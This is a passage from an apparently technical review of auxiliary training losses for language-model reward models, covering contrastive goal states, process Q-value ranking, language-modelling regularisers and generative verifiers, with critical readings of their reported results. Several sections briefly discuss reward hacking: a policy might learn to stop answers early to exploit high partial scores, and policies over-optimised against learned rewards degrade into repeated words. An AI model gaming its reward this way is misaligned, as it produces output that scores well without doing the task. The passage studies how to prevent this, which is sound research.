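Nath and colleagues tried λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and chose 0.5 because training was most stable.

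Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the loss has a narrow range. If both similarities are zero, the loss is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. If f⁺ rises to 0.8 and f⁻ falls to −0.2, the loss drops to 0.97. Its minimum is 0.63, which it reaches when the positive pair points in the same direction and the negative pair points in opposite directions. If the encoder collapses so that every similarity is 1, the loss is 1.63, so the contrastive loss discourages collapse.

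After training, Nath and colleagues average the final hidden states of all preferred responses in the training set to get a goal state h_g. They define the Q-value of a token as the cosine similarity between its hidden state and h_g. This requires no new labels and gives a score for every token of an unfinished response.

The theory does not fully support calling this similarity a Q-value. Nath and colleagues sample later tokens without a discount and take negative goals from dispreferred responses instead of at random. The similarity therefore reflects how typical a state is of preferred rather than dispreferred text, more than how likely the current text is to lead to that state. Cosine similarity also means that f can represent a ratio of at most e, or about 2.7, but the push in the puck example needs a ratio of 6. Dividing the cosine by a small temperature, as REED does, would remove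 the limit. Eysenbach and colleagues found that normalising the representations hurt performance, and left them unnormalised.

The loss may still help a reward model, which has to separate good responses from bad ones anyway. But the theorem no longer applies, so evidence that it helps has to come from experiments.

### Results on mathematics

For the mathematics experiments, Nath and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions to 12,518 problems from the training sets of two standard collections, GSM8k and MATH. This gave 257,584 preference labels, based on checking final answers instead of asking people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with the Bradley–Terry loss alone and once with the contrastive loss added.

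They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The last column gives the results of a variant that picks goal states at random.

| Test set | Bradley–Terry only | With contrastive loss | Contrastive loss, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
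| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| Asdiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| mawps | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| svamp | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

The gain is about 0.05 on GSM8k and 0.09 on MATH, whose test problems resemble the training problems. It averages 0.04 on the other five sets, which serve as out-of-distribution tests.

These tests use one solution per problem, so AUROC compares solutions to different problems. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when the same constant is added to every score for a prompt, so a model that ranks every problem's solutions perfectly can still have a poor AUROC. The contrastive loss might therefore help partly by making scores comparable across problems.

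That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss also improves rankings among solutions to the same problem. When each reward model picked the best of 50 solutions, its choice was correct 51.7% of the time on MATH with the contrastive loss and 43.8% without it, and 84.6% and 80.8% on GSM8k. The advantage shrinks on MATH and disappears on GSM8k when the model only has to discard the worse half. A majority vote among the top 25 solutions was correct 57.8% of the time on MATH with the loss and 56.5% without it, and 85.5% and 85.8% on GSM8k.

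The better rankings also led to better policies. Nath and colleagues trained a policy on each reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy on MATH was 45.1% with the contrastive reward model and 43.4% with the plain one, and on GSM8k 80.5% and 79.3%. The average gain over all seven test sets, weighted by their size, was 1.7 percentage points. Training on the contrastive reward improved the policy on all seven sets, while training on the plain reward made it slightly worse on four.

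Each of these figures averages four policy training runs that used the same reward model, so the figures don't measure how much the result would change if the reward models were trained from different seeds. In a single longer run, the contrastive version led by 1.6 points after one pass through the prompts and by 1.3 after five, averaged equally over the seven sets, so its lead did not come only from faster early learning.

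The contrastive reward has less of an advantage over direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the labels without a separate reward model. DPO reached 80.1% on GSM8k and 44.8% on MATH, almost the same as PPO with the contrastive reward, but did worse on the five out-of-distribution sets.

### Filtering solutions and steering text

The Q-values can also filter solutions before a majority vote. Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions per problem and discarded any whose Q-value fell below zero at any token. On MATH, this removed 66% of the solutions, raised the proportion of correct ones from 40% to 52%, and raised the vote's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.6%. On GSM8k, the vote's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0%.

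A vote among the five solutions with the highest ordinary reward scores was 59.7% accurate on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8k, so the Q-values were no more accurate than the scores. The advantage of Q-values is that generation could stop as soon as one turned negative. Nath and colleagues estimate that this would save 56% of the tokens on MATH and 26% on GSM8k, but their estimate excludes the computation needed to run the reward model alongside the generator.

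For conversations, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of dialogues with a chosen and a rejected response. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. The test set has about 8,550 pairs, so each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.5 points. The 2.3-point gain is larger than that, but it also comes from one trained model per method.

Changing the goal state steers a language model towards other qualities. Nath and colleagues used the average of 20 responses rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity as the goal state, and favoured continuations close to it. In 54.8% of cases, GPT-4 judged the resulting text more helpful than text from a model fine-tuned on the same examples. The 9.6% improvement in helpfulness claimed in the abstract is the difference between this win rate and the fine-tuned model's 45.2%.

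None of these experiments tests label efficiency. Every reward model for mathematics was trained on the same 257,584 labels, and the appendices contain no run with fewer. One appendix varies the number of responses used to compute the goal state from 1 to 30,000, but only after the reward model has finished training.

### Where the gain comes from

Results for the variant with random goals suggest that the choice of contrast matters more than having a contrastive loss at all. This variant takes its negative goals from arbitrary responses, which may answer different problems. The paper describes the sampling inconsistently, and the positive goals may have been random too. The variant matches the plain reward model on GSM8k and MATH but scores lower on every out-of-distribution set except svamp, four of the five. On Asdiv, the gap is more than 0.10.

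If any extra loss on the hidden states helped by preventing overfitting, random goals should have helped too. Random goals probably failed to help because a goal from another problem is easy to recognise by its topic, so the encoder can lower the loss without learning what makes a solution correct. A dispreferred solution to the same problem shares the topic, so the encoder has to find some other difference.

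Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PRTS*, describe a similar weakness in a robot policy. They treat a written instruction as the goal and contrast it with instructions for other tasks. They argue that this mainly teaches the network which task the robot is doing, and little about its progress. They therefore add a second contrastive loss that matches the instruction to states from its own task, with the most weight on states closest to completion. PRTS learns from demonstrations without preference labels, so its strong results on robot benchmarks aren't evidence about reward models.

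Even with goals from the same problem, the encoder could identify positive pairs just by recognising that both tokens belong to the same response, because the hidden state at a later token depends on all the earlier text, including the source. The filtering results suggest that it learned more than this, since a similarity based only on shared text would not measure closeness to an average of thousands of other solutions. A stricter test would take the source and the positive goal from two different correct solutions to the same problem. The dataset has enough solutions for this, with about 20 pairs per problem.

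The contrastive loss uses the same preference labels but applies each one to tokens throughout the two responses, assuming that a preferred response looks better than a dispreferred one at most points. That assumption is often wrong in mathematics, where an incorrect solution may begin with several correct steps. Picking goals only from the last tenth of each response should avoid many of these false negatives, yet it lowered the average AUROC on the out-of-distribution sets from 0.83 to 0.79, slightly below the plain reward model. Nath and colleagues don't explain the drop, which could be due to chance because each result comes from a single training run.

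### High scores for unfinished answers

Nath and colleagues acknowledge that training intermediate tokens to resemble good endings can give an unfinished answer a high score if it seems likely to end well. This is useful for spotting promising solutions, but wrong for a task such as creative writing, where a story that stops halfway should get a low score. A policy might also learn to exploit this by stopping early.

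The reward head makes the problem worse because it is a single linear layer on the same hidden state that determines the Q-value. On partial solutions to GSM8k problems, the reward and the Q-value have a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. The contrastive loss therefore largely determines what the reward measures on incomplete responses.

Replacing the linear head with a small multilayer network lowers the correlation to between 0.87 and 0.92 and reduces AUROC by about 0.02 on GSM8k and MATH, though the reward model still scores well above the plain one. Nath and colleagues looked for exploitation in the longer PPO run and found none, which they attribute partly to a low learning rate. In mathematics, an answer that stops early has no final result to mark as correct, so this problem would immediately lower accuracy. It could be harder to notice in open-ended writing.

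### Ranking the steps of a solution

When the scores of unfinished solutions matter, a designer can use step-level labels to train a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. Most such models learn to classify each step as correct or incorrect. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) instead train the scores to follow a particular order. Their Process Q-value Model (PQM) replaces the usual loss rather than adding a second one, but it builds in a similar assumption about how value changes along a sequence.

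Li and Li define the Q-value of a step as the log-odds that an ideal solver will reach the correct answer from there. They assume that the solver usually continues correctly from a correct step, and succeeds more often from a correct step than from a wrong one. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time once step 2 is correct and 10% of the time if step 2 is wrong. If step 2 has an 80% chance of being correct, the chance of success after step 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Completing step 2 correctly raises it to 0.9. Values therefore rise with each correct step, and by the same reasoning they fall with each wrong one:

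Q(last wrong) < … < Q(first wrong) ≪ Q₀ < Q(first correct) < … < Q(last correct)

Here Q₀ is the value before the first step. The gap is large because an ideal solver would rarely make the first mistake, so making it changes the chance of success far more than a correct step does.

The training loss enforces most of this order:

L = −(1/|C|) Σ_t log [ exp(Q_c,t) / (Σ_{q ≤ t} exp(Q_c,q) + Σ_w exp(Q_w + ζ)) ]

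C is the set of correct steps, Q_c,t is the value of the t-th correct step, and the sum over w covers the wrong steps. The sum over t starts at 0, with Q₀ fixed at 0. Each correct step has to score higher than the correct steps before it, and higher than every wrong step by a margin of about ζ.

If there is only one wrong step, the term for t = 0 is log(1 + exp(Q_w + ζ)), which is a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin ζ. Without the margin, a wrong step with a value of −4 adds only 0.02 to the loss. With ζ = 4 it adds 0.69, and training pushes its value lower. Maximum margin planning also uses a margin, but for demonstrated paths. Comparisons determine values only up to a constant for each prompt. Fixing Q₀ at 0 sets that constant, although this assumes that hard and easy problems start with the same odds of success.

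In one of the paper's examples, a solution goes wrong at step 4, when it subtracts 11 from both sides of an equation. PQM's value drops from −0.07 to −5.4 at that step, which corresponds to the chance of success falling from 48% to 0.4%. A classifier trained on the same data lowers its probability only from 0.85 to 0.63. PQM's sharper drop makes the error easier to find, but part of the drop comes from the required margin, so 0.4% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

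### How much the margin contributes

Li and Li trained their models on Math-Shepherd, a collection of solutions with automatic step labels. They tested each model by using it to pick the best of up to 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, judging a solution by its lowest-scoring step. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 39.8% with the classification loss to 51.4% with PQM.

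That is the largest gain in the paper, with ζ = 2. With ζ = 4, the gain is 8.0 points for the same solutions, and 2.6 and 2.0 points for solutions from two smaller models. With 500 problems, the sampling error on each figure is about 2 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The Llama result is also partly due to over-optimisation of the baseline, whose accuracy falls from 43.6% to 39.8% as the number of candidates grows from 8 to 128.

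Varying the margin shows its effect most clearly. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the best of 128 solutions from each generator. To save computation, Li and Li trained the ranking models in this test on 390,000 of the 440,000 solutions, but they trained the classifier on all of them.

| Loss | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
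| Ranking, ζ = 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| Ranking, ζ = 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| Ranking, ζ = 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| Ranking, ζ = 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Ranking, ζ = 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

Without a margin, ranking is worse than classification for two of the three generators. The order of the steps therefore can't fully explain PQM's advantage, much of which seems to come from the emphasis on separating wrong steps from correct ones. A fairer baseline would also tune the classification loss, for example by giving wrong steps more weight.

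PQM enforces only part of the order that its theorem gives for ideal solvers, because the training labels don't distinguish between wrong steps. Math-Shepherd marks every step after the first error as wrong, whether or not it contains a new mistake. When Li and Li also trained the model to rank the wrong steps among themselves, accuracy fell in most settings.

PQM needs a label for each step, whereas Nath and colleagues' method needs only one label per pair of responses. Step labels are easy to produce automatically in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, but not in ordinary conversation. Li and Li do not test how accuracy changes with the number of labels either.

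*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the PQM loss with ζ = 4 as one of three training objectives, alongside classification and squared error.

### Keeping scores consistent within a response

Other recent methods constrain how scores change from one token or step to the next. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that standard training uses only the score at the final token and discards the rest. The paper adds a penalty on differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that the score of a partial response approximates the expected final score. If half the likely continuations of a draft end with a score of 2 and half with 0, the draft should score 1. A promising unfinished answer should therefore score well, so users of the model need to score only complete responses or treat partial scores as forecasts.

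*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* penalizes differences between neighbouring scores more strongly when a second language model assigns the continuation a higher probability. The reasoning is that a predictable continuation adds little information about the response's quality, whereas a surprising one may justify a change in score. The method improved results on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and in policy training. However, the tests used smaller models, and other models judged the policies' responses. Training also requires the second model's probabilities, though the measured slowdown was small.

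In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply temporal-difference learning to process reward models, which moves each step's score towards what later steps imply. They report gains of up to 6.6% when picking the best of several solutions and up to 23.7% in tree search, which explores many partial solutions. They also report that 2,500 examples were enough to match what baseline methods achieve with 50,100. That 20-fold reduction is in the data for training the policy by reinforcement learning, where the method combines the reward model with automatic answer checks. It does not include the labels needed to train the reward model itself.

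## Language reward models that keep generating text

Researchers usually turn a text generator into a reward model by replacing the output layer that predicts the next token with a reward head. During training on preference labels, the encoder can then lose features it used for text prediction, including some that would have helped it score unfamiliar responses. Several methods keep the output layer and continue training it, with next-token prediction as the auxiliary loss.

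### Verifiers that also learn to write solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used this loss in an early verifier, a reward model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They also created GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems that Nath and colleagues later used. Their training has three steps:

1. They fine-tune a generator for two passes over 7,500 problems with written solutions.
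2. The generator writes 100 solutions to each problem, and a program labels each one by its final answer. This gives 750,000 labelled solutions.
3. They train the verifier for one pass on the sum of two losses, the squared error of its correctness estimates and the ordinary language-modelling loss. Both have a weight of 1.

The language-modelling loss uses the original written solutions, each repeated 100 times to match the amount of labelled data. The reward head has only two parameters, which scale and shift the output for one reserved token in the vocabulary. The outputs for all other tokens continue to predict text.

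When Cobbe and colleagues removed the language-modelling loss, the verifier chose correct solutions less often. They call the joint objective "a strict improvement" and plot the difference but don't state its size. They reason that a better grasp of how solutions are written should help the verifier tell good ones from bad. Starting the verifier from the fine-tuned generator instead of the original language model also helped slightly, which fits this explanation.

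However, the joint loss did not make verifiers useful when data were scarce. With few training problems, using a verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions was no better than generating one answer with a fine-tuned model. Cobbe and colleagues think that the verifier memorised correct answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. Dropout, a general regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced overfitting in verifiers that scored only complete solutions. The test of the language-modelling loss did not use dropout, so dropout might provide part of the same benefit more simply.

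*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) credits Askell and colleagues with a similar 2021 finding for preference labels. When they trained the reward model with a language-modelling loss on the preferred responses as well as the ranking loss, it transferred better to new tasks.

### How a new head damages a pretrained encoder

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains what can go wrong without such a loss. It compares fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only a new head.

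For example, suppose an input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and its correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the feature z = x₁ + x₂, so a head that multiplies z by 2 is correct. In every labelled example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing still learns the multiplier 2, so the score is correct for all inputs.

Fine-tuning can also change the feature z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both weights start at 1. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, so b₂ stays at 1. The head v starts at 0, and training increases v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 2. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1, which gives v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The model then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It fits every label, but gives an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 a score of 1.25 instead of 2.

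Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that when a linear network has good pretrained features and a badly initialised head, fine-tuning leaves some error on unfamiliar inputs throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. They propose training the head first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the head would already equal 2 after the first step, so fine-tuning would not need to change anything.

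They tested the three procedures on image classifiers, with ten test sets that differed from the training data. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

| Procedure | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two test sets that closely resembled the training images. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because it can improve them.

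Adding a language-modelling loss is another remedy. Suppose the example also has a text head that works well when b₁ = 1. If that head stays fixed, its loss holds b₁ near 1, so the reward head has to grow to about 2, and the score for x₂ becomes nearly correct too, even if x₂ is also 0 throughout the text data. If training can change the text head, that head can shrink as b₁ grows, and the score for x₂ rises only from 1.25 to 1.34. A real text head should be less able to compensate in this way, because it has to predict many thousands of tokens from the same features.

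### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, built a reward model around this idea. Their Generalizable Reward Model, or GRM, has a reward head and a language-model head on top of the same hidden states. The total loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_pref + α · L_text

with α = 0.01 by default. The reward head normally has one hidden layer, but they also test a linear version with α = 0.001. The language-model head plays no part in scoring once training ends.

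L_text has three versions. Here π(y) is the probability that the language-model head assigns to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the original model, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the dispreferred one.

- **DPO:** −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ). This is the loss of direct preference optimisation, and it trains the head to favour the preferred response more than the original model did.
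- **Reference-free DPO:** −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] ). This drops the original model and so saves memory.
- **SFT:** −log σ( β log π(y⁺) ). The name stands for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text. Only the preferred response appears.

With β = 0.1, the SFT version is almost the standard language-modelling loss at a tenth of the weight. For a response with a log-probability of −100, the loss is −log σ(−10) = 10.00005, which is almost exactly 0.1 × 100. This explains why Yang and colleagues got similar results from the standard loss when they cut α from 0.01 to 0.001. With 400,000 training pairs, the two forms scored 79.8% and 80.2% on one test of unfamiliar comparisons.

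### From an adversarial policy to a text loss

Yang and colleagues derive these losses from a contest between the reward model and a policy that exploits it:

min over r of { L_pref(r) + γ · max over π of [ E_π r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] }

The policy π maximises the scores of its responses, subject to a KL penalty for departing from the original model. The objective therefore penalises the reward model for high scores that a policy could easily reach, which directly targets over-optimisation.

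The best policy for the inner problem has a known form:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r = β[log π\* − log π_ref + log Z]. The maximum of the inner problem is the average of β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt but not on any particular response. It is therefore possible to evaluate it on the preferred responses. If their scores average zero, the maximum equals −β times the average of log π\*(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁺). Minimising it means raising the probability of the preferred responses under π\*, which is the SFT loss. The assumption about the average fixes the constant that comparisons leave free.

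Yang and colleagues derive the DPO term differently, by splitting off a share α of the preference loss and substituting the formula for r. The log Z terms cancel in the margin, leaving the DPO loss. In this derivation, the DPO term is therefore the preference loss in another notation and adds no new constraint. They suggest this may be why it helps less than the SFT term in practice.

In practice, GRM departs from the central step of its derivation, where the policy π\* is a function of the reward and changing one changes the other. It replaces π\* with a separate language-model head that shares only the hidden states with the reward head. Raising the probability of a preferred response under the language-model head does not force the reward head to lower the score of any other response, so GRM loses the protection against an adversarial policy. Yang and colleagues make the replacement because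 Z(x) sums over all possible responses, which takes too much computation. The reference-free loss does not follow from the derivation at all.

They also tried a version that kept only the reward head, dropped Z, and used a term that raises the scores of preferred responses. With 40,000 training pairs, it did no better than the baseline overall. Without Z to penalise high scores elsewhere, however, a model can satisfy that term by adding a constant to every score. This result is therefore weak evidence about the adversarial objective, and feature distortion is the more convincing explanation for GRM's results.

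### Results with 400,000, 40,000 and 8,000 pairs

The main experiments use Gemma 2B, a small language model, and training pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. Yang and colleagues test on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and two out-of-distribution sets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of answers to a fixed list of questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a frozen encoder, ordinary training and GRM with the SFT loss.

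| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Baseline | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Baseline | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 8,000 | Frozen encoder | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
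| 8,000 | Baseline | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

On HHH-Alignment, GRM beats the baseline by 6.4 points with 400,000 pairs, 8.4 points with 40,000, and 6.8 points with 8,000. Its advantage therefore does not keep growing as labels become scarcer.

These results measure label efficiency, which the contrastive experiments of Nath and colleagues did not. GRM with 8,000 pairs does slightly better on all three tests than the baseline with 40,000. With 40,000 pairs, it beats the baseline with 400,000 on both out-of-distribution tests but is 0.6 points behind on in-distribution data. On out-of-distribution comparisons, GRM therefore needs at most a fifth to a tenth as many labels to match the baseline.

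Even 8,000 pairs counts as scarce only by the standards of language models. REED used as few as 50 comparisons, and Bayesian REX used 66. The language-model experiments do not show that a language-modelling loss would help with a few hundred labels.

The saving is also less certain than it appears in the table. Yang and colleagues do not report how results vary between training runs. They show the effect of α on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, which are also their test sets, so the default value may suit those sets unusually well. GRM's default reward head is also larger than the baseline's linear head, but setting α to zero gives worse results on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the larger head is not responsible for the whole gain.

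Comparing the baseline with a frozen encoder directly tests for feature distortion. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen encoder beats the baseline by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. Yang and colleagues describe the baseline as worse on both out-of-distribution sets, but it scores 0.1 points higher on MT-Bench. With more pairs, the baseline overtakes the frozen encoder on every test set because the pretrained features need some adaptation to preferences. GRM allows that adaptation while limiting the distortion. Training the head first would aim to do the same without a text loss, but Yang and colleagues don't include it as a baseline.

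### Whether the text has to come from the preference data

With 400,000 pairs, the three text losses perform almost equally well. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment is 78.7% for SFT, 76.6% for reference-free DPO and 71.6% for DPO, compared with 70.3% for the baseline. DPO, which duplicates the preference loss in the derivation, scores slightly below an ensemble of three ordinary reward models, which reaches 72.2%.

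Because the SFT loss applies only to preferred responses, it uses each preference label a second time. To separate the effect of this reuse from that of general language ability, Yang and colleagues replaced the responses in this loss with an equal number of samples from web pages, scientific papers and books. With 40,000 pairs, this general text raised accuracy from 70.3% to 74.5% on HHH-Alignment and from 69.1% to 72.9% on MT-Bench. That is half of GRM's gain on the first set and nearly all of it on the second, although the text contains no information about preferences. The rest of the gain could come from training on text that resembles the responses to be scored, or from the second use of the labels. Training the language-model head on both preferred and dispreferred responses would distinguish between these explanations.

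### RewardBench and the unfavourable results

Yang and colleagues also used RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The next table shows the average over these four categories for Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. It includes reward models trained with a margin loss or label smoothing, two common ways of changing the preference loss itself.

| Method | Gemma, 400,000 | Gemma, 40,000 | Mistral, 400,000 | Mistral, 40,000 |
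|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.2 | 64.5 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| Margin | 70.2 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.6 | 61.1 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 71.0 | 65.2 | 76.6 | 69.3 |
| GRM linear, reference-free DPO | 70.2 | 61.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| GRM linear, SFT | 71.5 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| GRM, reference-free DPO | 70.2 | 66.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| GRM, SFT | 70.8 | 66.8 | 77.6 | 78.4 |

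With Mistral, the linear SFT version scores 3.2 points above the baseline when trained on 400,000 pairs and 10.1 points above it when trained on 40,000. This comparison is fairer than the previous one because both models have the same kind of reward head. Cutting the training set to a tenth lowers the SFT version's score by 1.2 points and the baseline's by 8.1.

The results for Gemma are weaker. With 40,000 pairs, the linear version with the reference-free DPO loss scores 61.7, 2.8 points below the baseline, and its reasoning score falls from 64.8 to 51.2. All four GRM versions also do worse than the baseline on ordinary chat in that setting. With 400,000 pairs, the ensemble beats three of the four versions, although it requires training and running three models.

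With 40,000 pairs and Mistral, more than half of the 10.1-point gain comes from reasoning, which rises from 57.9 to 82.5. Safety rises by 6.8 points, chat by 7.0 and difficult chat by 1.7. The reasoning score is also very unstable at this size, since the margin loss lowers it to 43.6 and label smoothing raises it to 79.7. A large part of the gain may therefore reflect an unusually poor reasoning baseline.

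The method still helped with far more data. Yang and colleagues trained every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a public set of about 700,000 pairs. It averaged 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same starting point and data. The reasoning score again improved most, from 86.4 to 92.3.

### Choosing and training against the learned reward

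To test for over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues use an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, in place of true human judgement. They label 20,000 pairs with this "gold" reward model, train the competing reward models on those labels, and then use the gold model to score the responses that each of them selects.

When the reward models picked the best of up to 405 responses, the gold scores of some baselines levelled off or fell beyond roughly 150 responses, even though their learned scores kept rising. GRM's gold score kept rising. With Mistral, it reached about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model, on a scale where a single response scores zero.

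The differences were larger when training a policy with PPO. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early, while GRM's rose along with its learned score. Some policies trained on the other rewards ended up repeating the same words. Yang and colleagues made the test severe by setting the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy to zero, and the gap might be smaller with that penalty in place.

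GPT-4o also compared the trained policies on 100 prompts. When the reward models used Gemma, it preferred the GRM policy in 68% of cases and the baseline policy in 27%. With Mistral, the figures were 73% and 21%. These judgements are useful supporting evidence because they don't depend on the gold model.

In another test, Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels at random. This worsened over-optimisation with the other reward models, but the GRM policy's gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not drop much afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic labels may not reflect real ones and call for experiments with human labellers. Random flips are a mild kind of error because they don't favour any type of response. People make more mistakes on close pairs and share biases, such as a liking for long answers, which a reward model can learn as if they were preferences.

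The gold model is larger than the Gemma reward models, but it has the same size and starting network as the Mistral ones. If it overrates certain responses, the Mistral reward models might overrate them too, and the test would miss the error.

### Ratings of several attributes

A text loss needs no judgements beyond the preference labels. In another approach, labellers also rate each response for attributes such as correctness or verbosity. As *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) explains, the network has one output per attribute and learns by minimising the squared error of its predicted ratings. The reward is a weighted sum of the outputs. Baxter's theory suggests that such related tasks could help to train a shared encoder, though every added rating takes human effort.

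*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found no benefit from the additional attributes. A model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on five attributes scored 92.4, possibly because the attributes conflict, as when a more complex answer is less helpful. Combining two kinds of helpfulness label worked better. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons, with a Bradley–Terry loss that accounts for the strength of each preference, scored 93.7. GRM's 87.0 was therefore no longer a leading score by the end of 2024, although the base model and data also differed.

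*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained many base models on either ratings or pairwise comparisons of the same responses. Training on ratings worked much better. But the comparison data leave out pairs that labellers could not tell apart, and ratings also show how good a response is, not only which one is better. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using a different kind of label than for using a different loss.

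*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains both objectives together on a shared representation. It reports that the attribute ratings make the Bradley–Terry score harder for a policy to exploit, while the comparisons improve the predicted ratings. This is closer to an auxiliary loss in the usual sense, but the benefit has to justify the cost of collecting the ratings.

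### Giving the verdict as text

A reward model can also do without a new head. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, ask a language model whether a solution is correct and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Learning to judge is then ordinary next-token prediction, and there is no randomly initialised layer to distort the encoder. The training loss is

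L = L_text(verdicts) + λ · L_text(correct solutions)

The second term also trains the verifier to write correct solutions, an idea from Cobbe and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues compared this loss with λ = 0. Adding solutions improved verification on every task, from sorting words to school mathematics, but adding too many made it worse, presumably because a heavy weight on writing weakens the training signal for judging.

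The simplest generative verifier was about as good as a standard one or slightly better. It improved substantially when it wrote out a check of each step before giving its verdict, with the score averaged over 32 such checks. The abstract reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%, but the 73% is the generator's accuracy with a single attempt and no verifier. On other mathematics tests, the generative verifier's gain over a standard one ranged from 0.5 points for elementary problems to 3.5 for abstract algebra.

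Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with GRM, which generates no text when it scores a response. A generative verifier that writes out its checks also benefits from extra computation when judging, so its advantage can't be attributed to inductive bias alone.

### Critiques as training targets

A model needs example checks to learn to write its own. Zhang and colleagues generated these examples with a language model, giving it a correct reference solution to help it find mistakes. Without the reference, many checks reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, because a random guess between two verdicts is right half the time.

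*MM-RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model on human critiques of responses about images and video. One head learns to write the critique, another learns to score the response given that critique, and the total loss is the sum of their losses. Training on the labellers' brief notes produced no significant gain, so the researchers expanded them into fuller explanations first. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) instead appends a generated critique to each response in the reward model's input. The preference loss stays the same, but the reward model needs a new critique for each response it scores.

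Training a model to write critiques can also improve its judgement. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that models trained only to write critiques, with no preference training, became better at choosing between pairs of responses on RewardBench. However, the critiques people liked best did not always lead to better revisions, so human approval is an imperfect target for training critiques.

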